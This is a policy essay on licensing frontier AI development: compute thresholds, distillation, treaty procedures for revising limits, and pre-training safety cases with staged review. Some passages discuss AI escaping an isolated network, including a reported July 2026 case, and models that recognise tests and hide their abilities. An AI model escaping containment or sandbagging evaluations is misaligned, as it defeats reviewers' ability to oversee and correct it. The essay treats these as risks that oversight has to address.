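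Compute has remained important since then, as the fivefold annual growth in compute for frontier training runs shows. Hooker's warning has held up better on the question of what to count. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, usually took about 1% as much compute and never more than about 14% for a large model. For Tarn, even 14% would raise the total only from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Much of the gain in capability was therefore already coming from work that added little to the compute total.

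The gap grew with reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. Developers make them partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. The simple formula, applied to pre-training, leaves out this reinforcement learning. The EU's law also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. MIRI's draft separately caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP, a limit that 1% of Tarn's original compute would exceed.

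If Epoch AI's estimates are right, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed GPT-5, the flagship model OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI had moved its effort to post-training. It roughly estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The experiments behind GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than those behind GPT-4.5, but a rule that covers only the final run would not count them.

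A model can also take more compute to train without being much more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. A regulator ranking models by compute would have put Grok 4 first, ahead of models that deserved at least as much attention.

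Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. A user can often get better results from the same weights by letting the model work longer or make several attempts. A licensed model might therefore do things in a large data centre that it didn't do in a smaller test, even without further training.

### A small model distilled from a large one

A start-up might train a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text written by Tarn's large model. The run would take 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a hundredth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. That is also just below 10²³ FLOP, the level above which EU guidance treats a language model as general-purpose, according to the law firm Steptoe. The start-up could finish the run in about ten weeks on 16 H100s, which Scher and colleagues estimate cost about $500,000 in 2025.

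Most of the computation took place in Tarn's model. Generating a token requires about two operations per parameter, so generating the text took 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seventeen times as much as training the small model. The EU's method would include this computation, but the total would still be far below 10²⁵ FLOP.

The small model won't necessarily match its teacher, but its size is a poor guide to how far behind it will be. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, scored 139.8. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, scored 140.4, and the difference is well within the margin of error. A compute trigger would miss the start-up's model unless the threshold were as low as MIRI's 10²² FLOP.

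#### Capability triggers

A capability trigger could cover the start-up's model whatever its size. The EU already uses one alongside its compute threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (as published by Prighter), a model can count as posing systemic risk if tests show "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides it has equivalent capabilities or impact, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

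These tests need a finished model, so they could support a licence to release a model but not a licence to train one. PauseAI, a campaign group, includes models expected to exceed GPT-4 in its proposed trigger, but concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce. Capabilities may be easier to predict in cases such as distillation, since the teacher model's known abilities give a rough idea of what the student model could learn.

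Somebody also has to choose which models to test. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³ FLOP, and the start-up's model would not be among them. The EU's law defines "high impact" capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a student slightly weaker than its teacher might not qualify. A test for a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, would cover the student if it had that ability, even after better models had appeared.

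#### Triggers based on the developer

A government could instead require a licence from any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI or controls more than a certain amount of compute. Outsiders can already estimate both for the biggest companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Under any plausible threshold, it would be fairly clear whether such a company needed a licence.

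This trigger avoids arguments about where one training run ends and the next begins. It covers experiments, post-training, small models and systems that a company uses only internally. If Tarn distilled its own large model, its existing licence would apply to the result, but the trigger would not cover an independent start-up with $500,000 of chips. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries, so the rule would have to count spending across the whole corporate group. The trigger could also cover a company that trains very little but buys a great deal of compute to serve somebody else's model to millions of customers.

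#### Combining the triggers

Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests to a compute threshold to find the most capable models, and user numbers to find the most widely used. A licensing body could similarly use compute to decide which large runs need approval before training, and capability tests to decide which smaller models need approval before release. A company-wide licence could cover everything the biggest developers do between those two stages.

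Even that combination would not stop the start-up from training its model. The best chance of preventing it is through Tarn's own licence, which could forbid Tarn to sell trillions of tokens of output to one customer, or require it to watch for buyers who seem to be copying its model. Either condition would make distillation harder. But if Tarn published its weights, the start-up could avoid any condition on Tarn's sales by generating the text on its own or rented chips. The remaining option is a compute threshold as low as MIRI's, which would burden university laboratories.

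## Who would set the threshold, and how would it change?

Negotiators who agreed on a compute threshold would have to keep revising it, and two trends require opposite changes. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a threshold meant to stop a dangerous capability has to fall. But chips also keep getting cheaper and training budgets larger, so a threshold meant to cover only the frontier has to rise, or it will soon apply to dozens of ordinary models.

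### Falling and rising thresholds

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the rate MIRI uses in its draft agreement. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP in four years. Training it in a month would require about 10,000 H100s today, roughly the smallest data centre that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find. In four years it would require about 120 H100s, and an installation of that size looks like any other air-conditioned building.

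The threefold rate comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and newer estimates disagree widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a gain of about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reports published estimates from 1.1× to 300× a year. In it, Anson Ho guesses 10×, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2× and 50×, and says his answer might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calculates 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025 and forecasts about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

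| Assumed yearly gain | Compute needed after four years for what takes 10²⁵ FLOP now | Chips needed to do it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | About 240 H100s |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | About 120 H100s |
| 10 times | 10²¹ FLOP | One H100 |
| 20 times | 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | One H100, for two days |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Tadepalli gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model, whereas Ho estimates the compute needed to train one, including post-training. MIRI looks at "catch-up" progress, meaning how little compute a later developer needs to match an existing capability level. MIRI's estimate is the fastest of the three and also the most relevant, because a safety threshold has to track catch-up progress. However, it rests on only a few years of data, and the lower rows of the table extrapolate far beyond them.

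Progress in training methods might also slow under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new methods and found that the newer ones help large runs much more than small ones. For runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. A ceiling that kept runs small would then deny developers some of the benefit of better methods. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10²³. Better training data is probably another large source of gains, and a treaty would not remove the existing large models that now produce much of it.

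Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

The pressure to raise the threshold is easier to measure. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, so a run of a given size would cost about a fifth as much after four years. If compute for frontier runs keeps growing fivefold a year, a threshold that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and follows the frontier would reach 6 × 10²⁷ after four years. A threshold that follows the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall to 1.2 × 10²³, a difference of a factor of 50,000. A government that wants both to watch the frontier and to contain a known danger therefore needs two thresholds.

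### Bargaining over the first number

Negotiators would argue over the models nearest to MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, above which training would be banned. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, from China, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, from OpenAI. Both figures are four to five times the ceiling, so neither company could train a replacement with as much compute. Raising the ceiling to 10²⁵ would let them do so, but it would still rule out another GPT-4 or Llama 3.1-405B, both American models.

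China might well accept that compromise more readily than the United States. DeepSeek trained a strong model with relatively little compute, and a tight limit hurts a developer like that less than one whose main advantage is enormous data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead. An American negotiator would presumably want a higher threshold, or something in return.

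The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models, which favours whoever trained a large model before the treaty, since a newcomer could not legally build its equal. Governments could not stop people from running DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, but they could shut down a closed model whose only copies are on its developer's servers. Governments have given up existing equipment before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships and listed them by name.

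MIRI set its ceiling low partly to leave room for better algorithms, but the margin is small. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a permitted run could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year, or after about six months if they became ten times as efficient each year. The draft relies on its research restrictions to prevent this. Its drafters call their numbers guesses. The limit on unmonitored chips in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is twice the level that Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes as clearly safe.

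### Ways of changing the number

Members usually change a treaty by adopting an amendment, which each government then accepts at home, and this can take many years. Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a change to its founding convention in November 1991 that took effect in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention* (1991). Another, adopted in 1993, took effect in 2002, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*. Both needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members. Governments also adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none won enough acceptances to take effect.

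IMO's *Conventions* describes a way to speed up treaty changes, called tacit acceptance. Under the 1974 safety convention, most technical changes take effect automatically unless objections come from more than a third of governments, or from governments whose fleets make up half the world's merchant tonnage. Changes now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. Under the treaty text on i-law, a government that objects does not have to follow the new rule. This works for shipping because ships have to call at foreign ports, where inspectors can detain unsafe ones. An AI company can do all its training in its home country, so a compute threshold would fail if the government with the largest data centres objected.

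The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, doesn't allow that escape. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals already controlled by an "adjustment", which binds everyone without ratification. The text published by METI, Japan's trade ministry, requires six months' notice and every effort at consensus before a two-thirds vote. At first, the winning side also had to represent at least half of all consumption of the chemicals. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this test with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. In an AI agreement, weighting votes by computing capacity would give the United States enormous influence, while requiring two separate majorities would let countries with little compute block a change.

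Members have used the power often. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from the second, fourth, seventh and ninth meetings, among others. Members voted for one set of changes on 7 December 1995, and most of them took effect for all members on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The power is also narrow. At the 1997 meeting, members adopted adjustments under the fast procedure and a separate amendment under the slow one, according to the United Nations. An AI treaty could likewise let members change the FLOP threshold by vote but require ratification before the licensing body could regulate something new, such as research.

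The EU has gone further and delegated changes to the European Commission. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission adopts the change itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. No single country can block the change. EU members accept this because they already share a parliament and a court, which the parties to a global AI treaty would not have.

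Both MIRI drafts let the head of a technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. In the version with an International Superintelligence Agency, ten of the council's 15 members make a quorum. If they can't reach consensus within 24 hours, they decide by a majority of those voting, so six governments could set the worldwide limit. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must both agree. Neither draft specifies whether a company must stop an approved run already under way if an emergency change puts it over the limit.

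Finally, governments could write a formula into the treaty, for example that the threshold falls threefold every January. They would only have to agree once, but they would have to guess the rate of progress. If progress were actually tenfold a year, the threshold would be more than 100 times too high after four years. If progress were only twofold, the threshold would be five times too low by then, and the licensing body would be reviewing harmless models.

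The last column of the table estimates how far a threshold would drift during each procedure if progress continued at threefold a year.

| Procedure | Whose agreement it needs | Time | Can a state opt out of the change? | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment, as for the IMO's founding convention | Two-thirds of members | 9 and 17 years in the two cases above | No | 20,000-fold or more |
| Tacit acceptance, as for safety at sea | None, unless enough governments object | 18 to 24 months | Yes | 5- to 9-fold |
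| Adjustment, as in the Montreal Protocol | Consensus, or two-thirds with both majorities | About 14 months, including notice | No | 3.6-fold |
| Commission decision, as in the EU | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 3 to 6 months after the decision | No | 1.3- to 1.7-fold |
| Emergency order, as in the MIRI drafts | One official, then the council within 30 days | Immediate | No | None |
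| Formula | None after the treaty takes effect | Immediate | No | Depends on the guess |

### The American limits on computer exports

The United States has long experience of revising a computing threshold. During the 1990s it required licences to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, which might have used them to design weapons. It rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The president could change the threshold, but from 1997 a law required him to justify each change to Congress.

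The limit rose repeatedly. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, counts five revisions between 1993 and August 2000. For civilian buyers in the group of countries that included China and Russia, the limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 28,000 by August 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records an increase from 85,000 to 190,000 in January 2002, which brought the limit to about 27 times its 1996 level. Ordinary computers were also improving quickly. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many office PCs would have needed a licence under the 1996 rules.

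Few computer exports needed a licence after the limits went up. The government issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, according to GAO's *Export Controls*. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* found that only 141 of 4,092 fast computers approved for sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999 required a licence.

Buyers could also avoid the limit by linking several smaller computers. By 2000, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, and GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. Government and industry experts also told GAO that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. By 2006 the government had switched to another unit, weighted teraflops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). A treaty that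 lets a body change the number but not the unit could have the same problem, especially as developers move more of their effort into post-training.

GAO repeatedly criticised the official reasons for the increases. Officials said that faster computers had become "widely available" and their export "uncontrollable", but GAO told Congress in 2000 that no law or regulation defined either term. The official reports to Congress that year also ignored clusters and discussed only some of the possible military uses. The limits seem to have followed the market more than any assessment of danger, since a computer that could help design a weapon in 1996 could still do so in 2002.

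The increases were defensible, because requiring a licence for every office PC would have cost exporters a great deal and stopped very little while foreign companies sold comparable machines. A worldwide treaty would weaken the argument about foreign competitors. But commercial pressure would still favour higher limits, while a safety threshold has to come down. Each cut would bring in laboratories and companies that had never needed a licence, giving them good reason to lobby against it.

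### Speed and consent

Critics of a fast procedure can reasonably object that governments would agree to a threshold without knowing what it would become. A state might join a treaty that leaves its universities alone and find, two years later, that six other governments had required them to get licences. It could not easily leave, because *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* requires a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. The Montreal Protocol also binds outvoted states, but they lose the use of a few chemicals, whereas a lower compute threshold could close a country's most valuable industry.

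A slow procedure has less obvious drawbacks. If the United States and China can't agree on a cut, the old threshold stays in force while better methods make every permitted run more powerful. Either government could therefore loosen the treaty by refusing to vote. If a formula instead lowered the threshold automatically unless the council suspended it, a deadlock would leave the rules getting stricter. Universities would bear most of the burden if the threshold fell too fast.

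How quickly a treaty must be able to change its threshold depends on the rate of progress. If progress is threefold a year, a vote on the Montreal model would leave the threshold less than four times too high. Negotiators could allow for that by starting with a lower number, so the case for giving one official emergency powers is fairly weak. At tenfold a year the error would be about 15-fold, and at twentyfold about 33-fold, which is too much to allow for in advance. Faster votes wouldn't help for long at those rates, because the threshold would soon have to be so low that inspectors could no longer find the computers.

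The best compromise is probably to let members set the threshold by supermajority vote and to limit how far any one official can move it between votes. Members would also need an agreed way to measure progress. The MIRI drafts would have the technical body test models trained in the licensed band, partly to judge whether the thresholds should move. Those tests would be useful evidence, but the body would gain authority whenever they showed that the threshold should fall, so governments would want to be able to check the results themselves.

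## What could a reviewer ask for before training starts?

Before training starts, a reviewer can study the developer's plans, inspect its premises and test its earlier models, but can't test the new model because it doesn't exist yet. Belfield proposes that developers file evidence of the capabilities and risks they expect, details of their security and a testing plan, and that they get comments from independent risk assessors. For Tarn's general-purpose run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a full application might have six parts.

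| Part | What Tarn would file | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, 20,000 H100s for 52 days, the training code and the sources of the data | Recalculate the compute and sample the data |
| Forecast | Expected results on tests of dangerous abilities, with margins of error | Repeat some of the small runs behind it |
| Security plan | Who can reach the weights, and which attackers the defences should stop | Inspect the site and hire people to break in |
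| Evaluation schedule | Which tests Tarn will run, and when | Look for long gaps between tests |
| Stopping conditions | Events that end the run, such as a test score far above the forecast | Hold a drill |
| Safety case | An argument that the run is acceptably safe | Look for missing steps and weak evidence |

### Protecting the weights

Reviewing security takes less guesswork about the model than reviewing the other parts, because inspectors can test a building and a network before any weights exist. RAND's scale grades defences by the attackers they should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 their highest-priority ones.

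A reviewer could base the required security level on the forecast. Tarn might need level 3 for a model much like existing ones and level 4 for one that could help design weapons. Belfield thinks companies may need help from their countries' intelligence agencies, especially for the top two levels. An international reviewer might then have to inspect defences that one member country's intelligence agency had helped build to keep out another member's spies.

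### How well can a developer forecast a model's abilities?

Developers can forecast a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The usual formula is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. The developer trains a series of small models and fits the other five numbers to the results. E is a floor that no amount of training gets below.

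A reviewer should ask how big Tarn's largest trial run was and how many combinations of training settings it tried at each model size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on models of up to 268 million. They found no usable pattern when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but the forecast was accurate with 256. They still warn that small errors compound as the forecast reaches further, and Tarn's model would have about 1,500 times as many parameters as their largest.

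A good forecast of the loss may be little help in predicting a particular ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 standard tests of language models. Only 18 of the tests (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the rest, performance jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. One test of common-sense questions had a smooth trend in one study and an irregular one in another that set up the models and questions differently. These were ordinary tests, so the 39% may not apply to hacking or biology. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, also finds that forecasts of individual abilities fail when those abilities change suddenly.

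*Small-Scale Experiments* cites a more encouraging result, that models with the same loss on the same training data have the same abilities, whatever their size or design. If Tarn is repeating what somebody else has done, a reviewer can test the older model instead. This doesn't help with a run meant to go beyond every existing model. The result also gives the reviewer a reason to ask about the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) likewise finds that training data largely determines how loss on one kind of text translates into loss on another.

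A reviewer could also ask for a forecast of post-training results. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results at 100,000, but that is only one doubling of a run already under way. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pre-training loss predicted later scores, with absolute correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. It also found that short runs can't reliably show where improvement will stop.

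A model's performance in other subjects is harder to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, the same mathematics training. On many other tasks, one model improved while the other got worse. Tarn might therefore forecast its model's mathematics score fairly well and still be surprised by how well the model can hack.

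### A safety case for Tarn's run

A safety case is meant to connect this evidence to a decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, the arguments that the developer has met it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

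Tarn's top claim might be that training the model, and testing it inside one data centre, creates no unacceptable risk of a serious cyberattack. The scope covers the planned compute plus 10% for post-training, but not use by customers or everyday use by staff. If Tarn wants to go beyond this scope, it has to write a new case. Four sub-claims support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
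|---|---|---|
| 1. The model will not be able to carry out a serious attack | The forecast, and hacking tests of Tarn's previous model | The ability appears suddenly, or the tests miss it |
| 2. If it could, it would not be able to reach outside computers | An isolated network that a hired team failed to escape from | The model finds a route the team missed |
| 3. Outsiders cannot steal the weights | An audit against RAND's level 3 | A state agency attacks |
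| 4. Tarn would notice a wrong forecast and stop in time | Regular tests, an automatic stop and records of drills | The ability appears between tests |

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written partly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how to support the first sub-claim for a finished model. The developer picks the easiest route to serious harm, such as helping a technical non-expert attack a power grid as well as a trainee security specialist could. It then chooses exercises that require the same skills and shows that the model fails them. Before training, Tarn can give those exercises only to its previous model, so it has to argue that the new one will fail them too. This makes the first sub-claim the weakest step.

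The other safeguards partly depend on that step. The model could attack somebody only if sub-claims 1, 2 and 4 were all false. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being false, independently of the others, the risk would be one in a thousand. But a model much more capable than Tarn expected would also be better at escaping the network and hiding its abilities from the tests. If the three sub-claims tended to be false together, the risk could be close to one in ten. OpenAI's models got past this kind of isolation in July 2026, so a reviewer should not rely much on the second sub-claim either.

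*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) would call the first sub-claim an inability argument and the second a control argument. For stronger systems, it also describes trustworthiness arguments, that the system could do harm but reliably won't, and deference arguments, which rely on the word of a credible AI adviser. Inability arguments are the most practical today, but they stop working as AI becomes more useful, since a system that can do half of all office work will probably have some dangerous abilities too. Trustworthiness is especially hard to argue before training because nobody has seen the model behave.

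In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that most AI safety cases start with a finished model and look for faults. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design, rather than because test planes don't crash. They want developers to start the safety case before development, and they object to splitting off a separate pre-training case. Tarn's filing would then be the first draft of a safety case that it keeps revising until it retires the model. According to Buhl and colleagues, nuclear regulators already comment on early drafts.

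It is less certain that safety cases can work for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that traditional safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI lacks. Even in older industries, there is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners think they help.

### Who has to prove what

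AISI reports that researchers disagree strongly about how likely frontier AI is to cause severe harm and which safety methods work. How this disagreement affects Tarn depends on the standard of proof.

If a dispute is unresolved or a test is inconclusive, Tarn can't proceed if it must prove safety, but it can if the reviewer must prove danger. Requiring the reviewer to prove danger before training would let nearly every first run through, because the reviewer has no model yet with which to demonstrate it.

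A numerical limit looks more neutral. Nuclear regulators use one for the chance of damage to a reactor core, and the International Civil Aviation Organization's risk matrix sets a lower maximum likelihood for more severe accidents. For AI, Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while a system is in use. Buhl and colleagues illustrate their method with a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Over one year of use, the 0.1% limit allows a probability 10,000 times as high.

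Experience alone can't show that a system's yearly accident risk is below either limit, 0.1% or 1 in 10 million. To be 95% confident, a regulator would need about 3,000 system-years without an accident for the first limit and about 30 million for the second. Engineers estimate a reactor's risk part by part, but such estimates aren't available for a language model. Goemans and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet evaluate numerical limits reliably for frontier AI, so they use a qualitative objective.

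Tarn's reviewer might ask three experts for the chance of a catastrophe and hear 5%, 0.01% and 1 in 100 million. The average is about 1.7%, which is over the 0.1% limit, but the middle estimate is under it. The decision therefore depends largely on who chooses the experts and the way to combine their answers.

A sensible rule would probably use different standards for different parts of the filing. The reviewer can reasonably require Tarn to prove that its security works and that it can stop a run. Neither side can prove much about the model's abilities yet, so the reviewer could approve only the first part of the run and ask for more evidence later.

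### Approval in stages

A staged licence might require Tarn to submit a checkpoint after an eighth, a quarter and half of the planned compute. Each stage after the first would double the compute, and Khatri and colleagues successfully forecast about that far ahead. The reviewer would approve the next stage if the checkpoint's results fell within an agreed margin of Tarn's forecast. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes a standard list of early signs of dangerous abilities. At set milestones, the developer would use a safety case to show that its system lacks them or that they are under control.

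Checkpoints can look weaker than they are because they have not had post-training. Clymer and colleagues recommend briefly training a model on the test tasks, using human demonstrations, to reveal hidden abilities. Reviewers should also allow for later improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's promise to test more often if progress exceeds its "safety buffer", but scores the company at only 25% on how it accounts for post-training, partly because the method lacks detail.

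Short checkpoint tests can also miss rare behaviour. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used 44 prompts to forecast the highest risk a model would show across a much larger number. The worst forecasts for Google's Gemma 3 models were too low by factors of 5 to 246, with no steady trend by model size. The experiment covered only one kind of output and one set of prompts, but it suggests that a clean result from a short test is weak evidence that a model is safe.

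*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports experiments in which a precursor inside the model predicted when an ability would emerge, typically 975 training steps ahead, compared with only 50 steps from watching the loss. If Tarn processes 16 million tokens a step, 975 steps would take about 78 minutes. The warning might come earlier in a longer run, but no committee could meet in 78 minutes, so Tarn would be wise to make the stop automatic.

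At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Tarn's 20,000 chips cost $960,000 a day. Pausing for three one-week reviews would add about $20 million to a $50 million run if the chips stood idle, and would stretch it from 52 days to 73. Tarn could save money by using the chips for other work. It could also keep training during the reviews, but then it would pass the quarter mark before the reviewer had finished reviewing the first checkpoint.

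A thorough review of the safety case would take much longer than a week. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six people spent about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months, on a single argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that rate, 30 applications a year would occupy ten full-time reviewers, and each review would cover only one kind of risk. Reviewers would have to finish most of this work before the run starts and use the checkpoints to test particular predictions.

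### What rival states could see

An honest application would be very useful to a competitor. The small runs behind the forecast show which methods and settings work, and the security plan shows a spy where the defences are. Tests for biological weapons may also contain dangerous information. Companies would have good reason to leave things out if Chinese officials could read American applications or American officials could read Chinese ones.

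Supervised access, which MIRI's draft treaty requires for training data, is a partial answer because it protects data quite well and ideas badly. Inspectors can't copy or memorise 15 trillion tokens of text, but an engineer who sees a better training method for ten minutes can explain it after returning home.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe technical ways to reveal less. A protected area of a chip could run only code that both governments had approved, so an inspector could learn a checkpoint's test score without seeing the weights. Inspectors could also repeat part of a training run in a data centre that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state and that most of their proposals need years of development. They suggest that physical inspections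 can often serve the same purpose in the meantime.

Secrecy also makes the review worse. The people who examined Google DeepMind's safety case had no description of the full system and no list of the hazards its engineers had considered. They had to write their own definition of "severe harm". A rival government with as little information would have to refuse the run or take much of the case on trust. It could check the total compute, the test scores and the automatic stop without learning many secrets, but it would struggle to judge the argument that connects them.

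### When nobody can write the safety case

Safety cases may fail for the systems that matter most. In 2024 AISI said it was not yet possible to build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the time. In a later post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, AISI researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write, "We can't yet write full and correct safety cases." Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team, in his talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes current ways of supervising advanced AI as inadequate even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

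One reply is that this is a good reason to refuse permission. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't deploy sufficiently advanced systems until they can make an adequate case. Applying the same rule to training would stop the most ambitious runs until safety research made such a case possible, which could take years. Supporters should admit that such a licence would, for the time being, be a ban in practice. People who think the risk is small will object to it for the same reasons they object to an explicit ban.

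A second reply is that reviewers can catch mistakes even if they can't certify safety. Google DeepMind had argued that an AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* disputes this by citing two accidents that involved no stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012. The reviewers also couldn't tell from the safety case which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees were expected to use the model. A developer could fix both problems before training.

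That is only one review, and finding some errors doesn't show that reviewers would find the worst ones. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a tidy document wins approval without making anything safer. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", so that the reviewer hears both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the British defence ministry have already considered and rejected risk cases.

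Staged review is most useful against ordinary failures, such as weak security, a poor forecast or a test that nobody scheduled. It would help much less with a model that could recognise a test and hide what it can do, because every checkpoint might look harmless. A cautious reviewer would have to refuse to approve a run if the developer expects it to produce such a model and has no other evidence of safety.

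## What could a reviewer ask for before a model is released?

Suppose Tarn has finished training its general-purpose model and wants to sell access to it. A reviewer can now test the model itself instead of relying on forecasts. The main questions are whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, whether Tarn's safeguards stop customers from using it that way, and how it behaves when it works alone for hours. Developers already run such tests. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, has chapters on weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control, and the first three include tests by outsiders.

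### Testing for dangerous abilities

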